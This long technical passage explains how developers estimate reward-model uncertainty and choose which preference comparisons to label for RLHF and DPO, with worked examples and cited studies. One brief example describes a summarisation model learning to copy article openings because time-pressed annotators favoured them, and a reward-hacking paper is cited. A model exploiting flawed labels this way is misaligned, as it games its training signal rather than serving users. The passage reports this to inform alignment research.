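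They therefore trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and checked whether the members disagreed most where their average prediction was furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in its error.

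The average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When a calibrated model gives a response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, but a model can have it without having learned anything. If the two responses appear in random order, a reward model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty more labels could remove.

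Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Starting there greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but the members may agree on the same mistakes. The correlation rose with ensemble size, so they suggest that thousands of members might be enough, or that developers may need to pretrain several separate models.

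### Fixed priors and trained differences

An epistemic neural network makes large ensembles much cheaper and gives their members a reason to keep disagreeing. It takes an extra input, called an epistemic index, and each value of the index produces a different plausible reward function. The version that Asghari and colleagues built works like this:

1. A pretrained model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called features.
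2. Each of 100 small prior networks turns the features into a score. Their weights are random, and training never changes them.
3. Each prior network has a partner, a difference network, whose score is added to its own.
4. After each batch of labels, training adjusts the difference networks so that each pair's total fits the labels. The pretrained model stays frozen during this step.
5. For a new comparison, the 100 pairs give 100 probabilities, and their variance measures the epistemic uncertainty.

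Suppose one prior network scores response 1 higher by 2.2 points and another scores response 2 higher by the same amount. On comparisons like those already labelled, the difference networks learn to correct both, so the two totals agree. On an unfamiliar comparison, the difference networks haven't been trained to do this, and if they add nothing to the gap, the totals predict 0.9 and 0.1, as in the split ensemble. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed this use of fixed random networks, arguing that existing methods lacked an effective way to represent uncertainty before seeing data.

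The additions increase the size of Asghari and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter reward model by well under 5%, and the large pretrained part needs to process each response only once. Osband and colleagues tested a related design on image classification. It predicted combinations of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks did, and used fewer parameters than two of those networks.

However, all 100 pairs use the same features. If the pretrained model's features don't reflect a factual error, none of the heads can detect it, and they may all confidently agree on the wrong response. Asghari and colleagues suggest that future work model uncertainty deeper in the reward model.

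The choice of prior matters too. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that networks with an ordinary random prior made confident but inaccurate predictions in the gaps between clusters of training data. A prior whose random values varied across the whole range of inputs did better. On eight general machine-learning datasets, it raised the average chance that a network was more uncertain about an unfamiliar input than a familiar one from 0.749 to 0.844. This doesn't show that the size of the uncertainty matched the size of the error any better, and the datasets didn't involve reward models.

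### A Bayesian last layer

A developer can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model if its last layer is linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the features. Instead of settling on one value for each weight, a Bayesian method keeps a distribution over plausible weights, which narrows as labels arrive. Let d be the difference between the two responses' features. The method maintains a matrix

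H = λI + the sum over labelled comparisons of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ sets how narrow the distribution is at the start, and p is the predicted probability that one response wins. The uncertainty in the reward gap of a new comparison is then √(dᵀH⁻¹d). *RewardUQ* applies the same formula to each response's features separately.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, length and accuracy, λ is 1, and the developer has labelled 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by 1 in length and not at all in accuracy. If we leave out the p(1 − p) factor for simplicity, the entry in H is 100 for length and 1 for accuracy. A new comparison that differs only in length, by 1, has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. One that differs only in accuracy, by 1, has an uncertainty of 1, so the next label should go to a comparison that differs in accuracy.

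*RewardUQ* also leaves out that factor, because p changes after each update and the whole sum would have to be recalculated each time. Without it, the estimated uncertainty depends on which comparisons people have labelled, not on what they chose. It falls by the same amount after 99 unanimous labels as after 99 labels that split almost evenly.

The method needs only one reward model and a matrix. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so the matrix has about 17 million entries. Like small heads, the method treats the features as given, so it can't measure uncertainty about whether they are the right ones. *Bayesian-LoRA* goes further by estimating uncertainty in small trainable additions inside the model. It uses 0.3% more memory and takes 23% longer to train than a version without uncertainty estimates.

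### Entropy of the policy

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer might instead use the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible responses. A simple way to estimate entropy is to sample several responses and average the negative log of their probabilities. This takes little extra computation because the policy already calculates those probabilities when it generates the responses.

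Policy entropy reflects the variety of the policy's outputs, not uncertainty about what people prefer. A policy asked to name a cat may spread its probability over hundreds of good names, and labels comparing them would add little. Entropy may be close to zero on a question about a common misconception because the policy keeps repeating the same wrong answer, yet a label comparing that answer with a correct one could be very useful.

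Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network, is a closer substitute for an ensemble. One of the methods in *RewardUQ* trains a policy with DPO and dropout, then measures how much the implied rewards vary across several runs with different parts switched off. This avoids training separate models but requires repeated runs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that dropout was often less accurate than a single ordinary model, though it tested general models rather than reward models.

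### Whether the estimates have improved

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained an ordinary reward model and an epistemic neural network made of ten small heads on 40,000 simulated labels each. The two predicted single labels about equally well, but the epistemic network was much better at predicting labels jointly. Joint prediction is a sensible test because it distinguishes the united ensemble, which gives two labels on the same comparison a 0.5 chance of agreeing, from the split ensemble, which gives them a 0.82 chance. The researchers call the result a sanity check, and their simulated annotators, unlike real people, followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

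*RewardUQ* runs a broader test, comparing ensembles of small heads, ensembles that also adapt the pretrained model, dropout with DPO, and a Bayesian last layer. It trains the reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. It ranks methods higher if they are confident in correct predictions and uncertain about wrong ones.

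The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the pretrained model frozen improved a lot when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences rather than a general language model. Most earlier studies started from general models, so their uncertainty estimates may have been worse than necessary.

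Calibration was similar across methods in the two model sizes examined most closely, with average errors below 0.1 for predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds around them. The error for the bounds counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so even bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would score perfectly. The ranking avoids this problem by giving no credit to a method that is never confident. However, it checks predictions against recorded labels, so a prediction can count as wrong merely because the annotator took the minority view.

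These tests make it easier to choose an estimator, but neither repeats Gleave and Irving's check of whether disagreement is highest where the reward model is most wrong, so it is unclear how far their best correlation of 0.36 would rise with current models. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test whether better estimates lead to better choices of comparisons or a better policy.

### Two poems, a political question and a missed error

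When two poems are equally good, each annotator picks one more or less at random. The reward models' predictions of which poem people prefer may differ at first, so a few labels are worth collecting. Once the models all predict about 50%, the expected information gain is close to 0 and there is little reason to label the pair again. Letting annotators mark a tie can speed this up, because one "equally good" label provides information that would take many forced choices to reveal. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the pair was left out.

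Suppose one response to a political question argues for a tax rise and another argues against it. Half of the annotators choose the first 95% of the time, and the other half choose the second 95% of the time. The overall split is 50–50, as with the poems, but here the annotators have firm preferences. Two labels from the same person would agree about 90% of the time, against 50% for labels from two people picked at random. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses can't predict which response a given annotator will choose. It could learn to predict much of this if it also received information about the annotator, so whether disagreement is irreducible depends partly on the information the model receives.

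Dwaracherla and colleagues think that differences between people cause most of the variation in labels, because one person is unlikely to keep changing their mind about the same comparison. In their simulator, two labels on the same comparison agreed about 62% of the time on average, which is about the rate expected if every comparison split people 74 to 26. That figure comes from a model fitted to human labels rather than from repeated human labels, but the two researchers who labelled summaries for *Human or Synthetic?* agreed at a similar rate.

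Most reward models give each response one fixed score and represent all of this variation as randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula. *RewardUQ* describes an alternative that gives each response an average score and a spread, where a wider spread moves the predicted preference probability closer to 50%. The spread can show that people disagree, but not who holds which view. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and repeated annotations of the same item for human variation. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how the policy should answer the political question, because someone would still have to decide whose preferences count or whether the policy should present both sides.

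A subtle factual error is harder to detect. Suppose one response is fluent but gets a date wrong, and the other is clumsy but correct. Nine out of ten annotators miss the error and choose the fluent one. With enough labels, every reward model in the ensemble predicts a 0.9 probability that annotators prefer the wrong answer, as in the last row of the table, and the expected information gain is 0. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the mistake, and the labels from the one in ten who checks the date would look like noise.

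In an early summarisation project that Gleave and Irving describe, the model had learned to copy the opening sentences of articles after 60,000 comparisons. The project's researchers thought that annotators were short of time and preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy. The members of an ensemble trained on those labels could have agreed almost completely, because uncertainty estimates concern what annotators will choose, not whether they are right.

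Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption caps any predicted preference at 95% and stops a single careless label from changing the reward model too much. It doesn't help with the wrong date, because the annotators who miss it all make the same mistake.

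## Rules for choosing which pair to label

Which pair to label depends on what the labels are for, as well as on the estimates of uncertainty. A developer who wants to find the best response may need to label a different pair from one who wants accurate scores for every response.

### Three responses, three possible choices

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to the same prompt at 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.8 ± 1.0 for B and 0.0 ± 0.3 for C, and the budget allows one label. A's score minus B's could be as low as 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.0 or as high as 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that A beats B is therefore between 27% and 80%, a range 53 percentage points wide.

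| Pair | Estimated gap | Range of the gap | Width of the range of winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.4 | 53 points |
| A–C | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 11 points |
| B–C | 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 33 points |

Melikidze and colleagues tested a maximum-uncertainty rule called InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest range of winning chances, here A–B. A rule that picks the pair with the largest estimated gap chooses A–C. Their own rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the largest gap the ranges allow. It chooses B–C, where the gap could be 3.1.

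The choice of pair also depends on whether uncertainty is measured in raw scores or in winning chances. In raw scores, the range is 2.6 wide for B–C and 2.4 for A–B, so a rule that used scores would pick B–C. InfoMax uses winning chances and picks A–B, because a change in the gap affects the winning chance much less when one response is already far ahead, as in B–C.

These ranges pair one response's highest plausible score with the other's lowest, so they overstate the uncertainty if the reward model makes the same error on both.

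### How much one label reveals

Optimal design is the part of statistics that deals with choosing measurements before making them. Here the measurements are labels, and the unknown quantities are the reward model's weights, θ. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the information in one comparison follows in four steps:

1. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The reward gap is θᵀz, and response 1 wins with probability p = sigmoid(θᵀz).
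2. Let a be 1 if response 1 wins and 0 if it loses. The log of the label's probability is a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p).
3. The gradient of that expression with respect to θ is (a − p)z.
4. The second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information in the comparison, p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

The result does not depend on the label a, so a developer with an estimate of p can calculate the information before paying for the label.

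The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so with the same z, nearly three labels on the lopsided comparison give as much information as one on the even comparison. But the information also depends on z, and a larger difference in features often means a larger reward gap. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is p(1 − p)z², which is 0.20 at z = 1, 0.42 at z = 2 and 0.28 at z = 4. It peaks near z = 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so the most even comparison isn't always the most informative.

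Adding up the information from all the labelled comparisons, plus the starting term λI, gives the matrix H from the Bayesian last layer. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of H as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume. There are far too many possible sets of comparisons to check them all, so a greedy rule picks one comparison at a time, choosing the candidate with the largest

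gain in log det H = log(1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z).

The term zᵀH⁻¹z is the squared uncertainty in the reward gap, so the rule favours comparisons that look fairly even but whose gaps are uncertain. If each ± in the three-response example is a standard deviation and the errors are independent, the gains are 0.23 for A–B, 0.12 for B–C and 0.01 for A–C.

The rule takes little compute. With 4,096 features, scoring a candidate takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token. Generating the candidates and extracting their features takes more compute than scoring them.

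Liu and colleagues point out that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, so a poor current estimate can lead to poorly chosen comparisons. Before the first batch, an untrained reward model may assign p = 0.5 to every pair, and the rule can then only spread the labels across the features.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also objects that D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty among the candidates, narrow ranges regardless of where they lie. The gap between B and C has the widest range in the table, but the whole range is above zero, so the reward model can already rank the two responses. The range for A–B includes zero, so a label there could settle the order. The paper instead divides each comparison's uncertainty by the size of its gap, which directs labels towards near-ties.

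### Optimal design for DPO

With DPO, the policy's own features can take the place of a reward model's. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat everything below the policy's last layer as fixed. They assume that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its last-layer features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The implied reward gap is then

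β · (θᵀz − b),

where b is the log of the ratio between the reference policy's probabilities for the two responses. Since b is known, DPO becomes a logistic regression much like the one above, and the same greedy calculation applies with an extra factor of β². One version of the method collects labels as it goes, and another also uses labels from earlier work to improve its choices. Kveton and colleagues apply the method to fully labelled datasets too, to save computing time, but that is filtering and saves nothing on labels.

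Freezing the lower layers is a strong simplification, because DPO normally changes them. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, instead use the gradient of the implied reward, which records how the reward would change if each of the policy's parameters moved slightly. Their rule picks the comparison with the largest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

and V adds up ggᵀ over the comparisons already chosen. This is the earlier uncertainty formula with gradients in place of features, and without the factor p(1 − p). A comparison scores highly if it would change the policy in a direction that previous comparisons haven't covered.

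Gradients take much more compute and storage than last-layer features. Each response needs a backward pass through the model, and a full gradient has one number per model parameter. Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights, about 1–2% of the model's size, and then compress each gradient with a random projection to, for example, 8,192 numbers. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 1% added weights and four bytes per number, the projection cuts the storage for 10,000 responses from about 2.8 terabytes to about 330 megabytes.

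Longer texts tend to produce smaller gradients, so without correction the rule favours short responses. A developer could then end up with few labels on the detailed answers that many users want. Scaling every gradient to length 1 removes this bias.

### Labels that matter to the policy

D-optimal design treats uncertainty about every weight as equally worth reducing, even if some weights hardly affect what the policy writes. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing pairs to improve the reward model overall doesn't necessarily improve the agent trained on it.

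Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion from the final policy instead. Their design minimises

trace(I(θ) · Σ⁻¹),

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen comparisons and I(θ) measures how strongly each weight affects the policy's output probabilities. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of a DPO-trained policy is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove that no way of training on the same labels can do better, on average, than a smaller constant times the same quantity.

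Suppose some comparisons differ only in length and the rest only in accuracy, and accuracy has nine times the weight in I(θ). If a share q of the labels goes to length, the trace is 1/q + 9/(1 − q). A D-optimal design splits the labels evenly, which gives 20. Assigning a quarter to length and three-quarters to accuracy gives the minimum, 16. The even split needs 25% more labels to reach the same bound.

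The best design depends on the best policy's weights, which are not yet known, so Han and colleagues use the starting policy's weights instead. They can then choose every comparison before collecting any labels, which suits a single large order from a vendor. In a simulation with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, their design's shortfall was 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of Lin and colleagues' rule. The original rule relies on retraining between batches, which the one-batch version omits. The simulation also matched Han and colleagues' assumptions exactly.

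### Looking for the best response

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins. The usual goal is to find the best option while rarely choosing poor ones. For a language model, the options are the responses to a prompt.

Double Thompson sampling, a common approach, draws one plausible reward function at random, such as one member of an ensemble, and picks the response that function scores highest. It then draws another function to pick the second response in the same way. If both draws give the same response, the system has to draw again or choose the second response by another method. With the scores above, and again treating each ± as a standard deviation, A scores highest in about 58% of draws, B in about 42%, and C almost never, so nearly every label compares A with B.

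Melikidze and colleagues also tested a deterministic rule called MaxMinLCB. For each response, it finds the rival against which that response has the lowest worst-case chance of winning. It then picks the response whose lowest chance is highest and pairs it with that rival. In the example, the lowest chance is 27% for A (against B), 20% for B and 4% for C, so the rule pairs A with B.

These methods all need a score and an uncertainty for each response rather than for each pair. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline generates 30 responses per prompt, which make 435 possible pairs, but the pretrained model, which takes a lot of compute to run, only has to process the 30 responses.

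Finding the best response is a narrower goal than learning the reward function. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes a reward model that identifies the best of three responses but can't rank the other two. This model would be good enough for sampling several responses and showing the user the best one. In reinforcement learning, though, the policy may produce mostly mediocre responses at first, and it improves only if the reward model scores slightly better responses above poor ones.

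Bandit theory also measures regret, the total amount by which the chosen options fell short of the best one. Regret matters when the people giving feedback are users who need a good answer. It matters less to a developer buying labels, because a paid annotator can compare two bad responses at no extra cost.

### Prompt entropy, then reward margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule for DPO that needs neither a reward model nor an ensemble. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, each round worked like this:

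1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random.
2. Have the policy write eight summaries for each prompt, and estimate its entropy as the average of −log π(y|x). Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Generate two summaries for each remaining prompt and calculate the margin between their implied rewards, |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|.
4. Label the 128 pairs with the largest margins, then retrain the original policy on all the labels so far.

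The rule chooses large margins because the DPO gradient gives more weight to comparisons that the policy gets wrong. At a margin of 3, a label that agrees with the policy has a weight of 0.05 and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.95. Labelling pairs with large margins is therefore a way to look for confident mistakes, and Muldrew and colleagues found many among the pairs the rule selected. However, the rule can't rank the first batch, because every margin starts at 0.

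The entropy step adds a lot of computation. It requires 65,536 summaries per round, and the pairs need another 4,096, so the policy writes about 544 summaries for every label, compared with 32 for the margin step alone. Entropy also tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers, because the calculation sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Muldrew and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding entropy and recommend using the margin alone. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) adapts the two-step version for a test with newer models.

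### Asking only when the model is unsure

A query-or-skip rule considers each comparison as it arrives and decides whether it is worth a label, so unlike rules that rank a pool, it doesn't need all the candidates at once. Ji, He and Gu (2025) built one for DPO in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. The system requests a label if the margin between the implied rewards is at or below a threshold γ. Otherwise, it trains on the policy's own prediction as the label.

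With the threshold at 1.3, this rule would send A–B, which has a gap of 0.2, to an annotator, and the other two pairs would be labeled automatically. Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule would send A–C to an annotator. Both methods train with DPO and use the same quantity to choose pairs, but they send opposite kinds of comparison to annotators.

The check takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates the margin during training. But with human annotators, training would have to pause for labels or continue without them. Ji and colleagues avoided this by using datasets that already had labels and revealing them only on request. They acknowledge that asking people during training might be slower than collecting all the labels at once.

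In the first version of their paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024) reported saving about half the labels. Their method used 32,000 of 62,000 labels and averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, against 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all of them. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after about 35,700 labels. Since the remaining labels, nearly half the total, added almost nothing, a method could skip that many without being good at choosing which to keep.

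The final version reports a larger saving. With 16,000 labels, the method averaged 65.9 on three benchmarks, against 62.8 for DPO with all 62,000. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the method scored slightly lower than DPO on two tests of open-ended answers. When Ji and colleagues skipped the comparisons the policy was confident about, without training on its predictions, they needed 34,000 labels and averaged 62.9. Selection alone roughly matched full DPO with about half the labels, and the improvement beyond that depended on training on the policy's predictions.

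About 76% of the policy's labels matched the recorded ones. At a threshold of 1.3, the policy gives its preferred response at least a 79% chance of being the better one, so it was somewhat overconfident. Training on its own predictions probably also widens the margins, which would leave fewer comparisons for annotators to check.

When two poems are equally good, confidence in which is better stays below the threshold, however many similar pairs people label. A confident factual mistake clears the threshold, so the policy trains on its own wrong answer.

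### Choosing 64 comparisons at once

Annotators work in batches, so a developer usually has to pick many comparisons before seeing any of the labels. A rule that scores each candidate separately and takes the top 64 can choose 64 near-copies of the same comparison. For instance, the reward model might be most uncertain about a particular tax deduction, and the pool might contain dozens of prompts about it.

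The greedy log-determinant rule prevents this by updating H after each pick, which doesn't require the label. Suppose the top candidate has p = 0.5 and a squared uncertainty of 4. Choosing it gives a gain of log 2, or 0.69. The squared uncertainty of an exact copy then falls to 2, so choosing the copy would add only 0.41, the next one 0.29 and the 64th about 0.02. All 64 copies add a total of 4.2, while 64 equally uncertain comparisons with nothing in common add 44.4. The rule can still choose a copy when nothing else would add more, which is reasonable because a single label is noisy.

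Lin and colleagues do the same with V, recalculating the gradients and retraining the policy only once per batch. Han and colleagues get variety by calculating what share of the labels each kind of comparison should receive, then drawing pairs at random in those proportions. Muldrew and colleagues' rule does not ensure variety, and they suggest a measure of batch diversity as future work.

Allowing only one comparison per prompt is simpler, but it doesn't help if the prompts are near-copies of each other. The mathematical methods have a similar weakness, since they can only distinguish comparisons that differ in the features or gradients they use.

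### Choosing prompts as well as responses

A developer can generate two responses to each of many prompts and choose which prompts to label, or generate many responses to a few prompts and choose which pairs to compare. Han and colleagues set up both versions with a budget of 175 labels and used the design to make the choices. In the first, they had two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 prompts to label. In the second, they had eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The second version produced 4,900 candidate comparisons from 1,400 responses, while the first produced 1,000 from 2,000. Generating more responses per prompt therefore gives more pairs to choose from with fewer responses overall, but the labels are limited to the 175 prompts picked at the start.

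*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* notes that most methods draw their prompts uniformly at random and argues that a small labelling budget calls for more care. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) first choose the prompt with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. For the scores above, this difference is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0. A prompt with one response at 5.0 ± 0.2 and another at 0.0 ± 3.0 gets only 5.2 − 4.8 = 0.4, because the second response, though very uncertain, can't be the best one. The method then compares the response with the highest upper bound against one drawn at random.

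The theoretical version draws that opponent from all possible responses. For a language model, most of these would be meaningless strings of tokens, so beating one would show very little. The practical version instead estimates the policy's uncertainty with dropout and chooses comparisons in batches.

Selecting prompts changes the mix of tasks in the training data. Mehta and colleagues prove a guarantee about the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt, so a rare request counts as much as a common one. A developer who cares more about average performance could weight each prompt's score by how often users ask something similar.

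### Responses missing from the pool

A selection rule can't choose a response that hasn't been generated. Suppose the best way to answer a prompt is to work through an example, but the policy does this in only 1 of every 10,000 responses. In a pool of 16 responses, the chance that at least one works through an example is about 0.16%.

An exploration bonus changes what the policy generates. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025), each round takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and an annotator compares them. The method, XPO, then trains on all the comparisons so far by minimising

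DPO loss + α · the sum of log π(y′|x) over the reference policy's responses y′,

where the DPO loss is a sum rather than an average. The added term is smaller when the new policy gives y′ a lower probability. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, lowering those of typical responses raises others, and the policy tries more unusual answers. If one of them is good, the labels reinforce it. If it is bad, the labels count against it. The coefficient α sets the strength of the bonus.

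The term takes little extra computation, because y′ is already in the labelled comparison and DPO already needs its probability. XPO doesn't rank candidates or skip any, so it saves labels only if the new responses are more useful to compare. A developer could also generate a pool with the bonus and then apply a selection rule to it.

Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling can fail badly without a bonus, using a case with only two possible responses where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO may then remain well short of the best policy for up to ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds of one label each. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 but fewer than two when β is 0.1, so the result matters mainly when β is small enough to let the policy move far from the reference.

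### What the guarantees assume

Nearly all the proofs assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one, with one fixed reward function underlying every annotator's choices. They therefore don't cover circular or shifting preferences, and they guarantee only that the trained model learns what annotators choose, including their mistakes.

The proofs need a limit on how complicated the reward can be. Kveton and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that the prompts and responses vary enough to reveal every weight. Mehta and colleagues assume that the reward is smooth in a particular mathematical sense. Lin and colleagues prove their bound for a very wide, fully connected network and argue that it extends to the transformers used in language models.

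Han and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that each prompt's candidates differ in every direction that matters. If all the responses are near-duplicates, some of the weights can't be learned from any number of labels. Their proof for the version that uses the starting policy's weights also requires the best policy to be close to the starting one, but a developer may be buying labels because the two are not close.

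For query-or-skip rules, Ji and colleagues prove that the number of labels stays bounded however many comparisons arrive. The proof assumes a minimum gap between the best response and any worse one. It covers a simpler algorithm that uses fixed features and measures uncertainty with a matrix like H, and they say it doesn't carry over to the DPO method they tested, which uses the margin.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too loose to help decide how many labels to buy. Kveton and colleagues show that the error in the implied reward gap is at most roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the square root of the number of labels. With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, that ratio is about 41, yet a gap of 3 already gives the higher-reward response a 95% chance of winning. Bringing the ratio down to 1 would take about 17 million labels. The true error may be much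 smaller, since the formula leaves out constants and describes a worst case. But a bound on a rule's error doesn't show that the rule beats random selection, which may satisfy a similar bound.

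## Whether close calls or clear gaps teach more

Muldrew and colleagues' rule sends annotators the pairs with the largest margins, while Ji and colleagues' rule sends them the pairs with the smallest. Choosing small margins reflects the view that close calls are informative because their labels are hard to predict, which is also why the p(1 − p) factor is largest for them. On the opposing view, clear gaps are informative because the policy can learn which way to change from the contrast between a good response and a bad one.

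### Settling the order of every pair

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, makes the fullest argument for close calls. Their goal is a reward model that puts every pair of responses in the right order, so what matters is whether each reward gap is above or below zero. Their simpler algorithm repeatedly labels the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the gap's range − |estimated gap|.

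This is how far the range would have to shrink before it excluded zero. For the three responses in the previous section, it is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 for A–B, −0.5 for B–C and −1.5 for A–C. A negative value means the order is already settled, so the rule selects A–B for labeling. An older rule selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap. It would choose a pair at 0.01 ± 0.02 over A–B, although a label on that pair would reveal much less.

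Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save with an example in which each of d pairs depends on a different feature. Suppose d is 100, and 99 pairs have a true gap of 1 while one has a gap of ε = 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair's order is roughly proportional to 1/gap². A rule that evens out the uncertainty gives every pair about as many labels as the hardest one needs, so the total grows as d/ε², which is 10,000 here. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs once it has settled them, so its total grows as d + 1/ε², which is 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

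They also prove a general result for a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds. It starts by spreading labels widely, then drops pairs from its list of unsettled ones when their estimated gaps exceed a threshold, which halves each round. Apart from logarithmic factors and some start-up costs, the number of labels grows with

ρ* = the smallest possible value of the largest (uncertainty / gap)² among the pairs,

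where the minimum is over all ways of dividing the labels. No algorithm with the same guarantee can do much better. If no true gap is larger than 3, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in their lower bound. But the algorithm finishes by buying a second label for every comparison it chose in the main rounds, because its confidence formula doesn't hold for labels that influenced later choices.

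Zhao and Jun fitted a linear reward model to frozen features from a two-billion-parameter model, revealing Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out labels better than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while picking the comparisons with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the responses chosen under the greedy rule higher on average than those chosen under every alternative, but the advantage over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

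Choosing pairs only by the smallest gap did far worse in a synthetic test of the round-based algorithm. The two options differed in nearly the same way in all 40 hard pairs, so labelling those pairs revealed little about the other 60.

The weakness of this approach is that its goal counts every pair equally. In the example with 200 labels, half go to a pair where annotators prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and getting that order wrong would hardly affect users. The proofs also don't cover exact ties. With two equally good poems, the range keeps narrowing around zero but never excludes it, so the pair never counts as settled. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final policy.

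### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference in quality between two responses can matter more than the quality of either one. In a toy experiment, they measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Their three-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings over three reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

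The policy learned a direction from the contrast between the two examples and went much further that way than either one. The result was absurd for headings, but the same effect can be useful when the direction is better reasoning or fewer errors.

Geng and colleagues ran a realistic-scale experiment on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Its developers had built its preference data from the responses of much larger models, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and always treated the larger model's response as the winner, so they didn't have to pay for labels. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. GPT-4o agreed with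 80.5% of the assumed labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave 62.9.

To find out how large the gap needs to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap in score grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models made the policy worse. Both responses in each pair were much better than what the policy could write, and training lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour.

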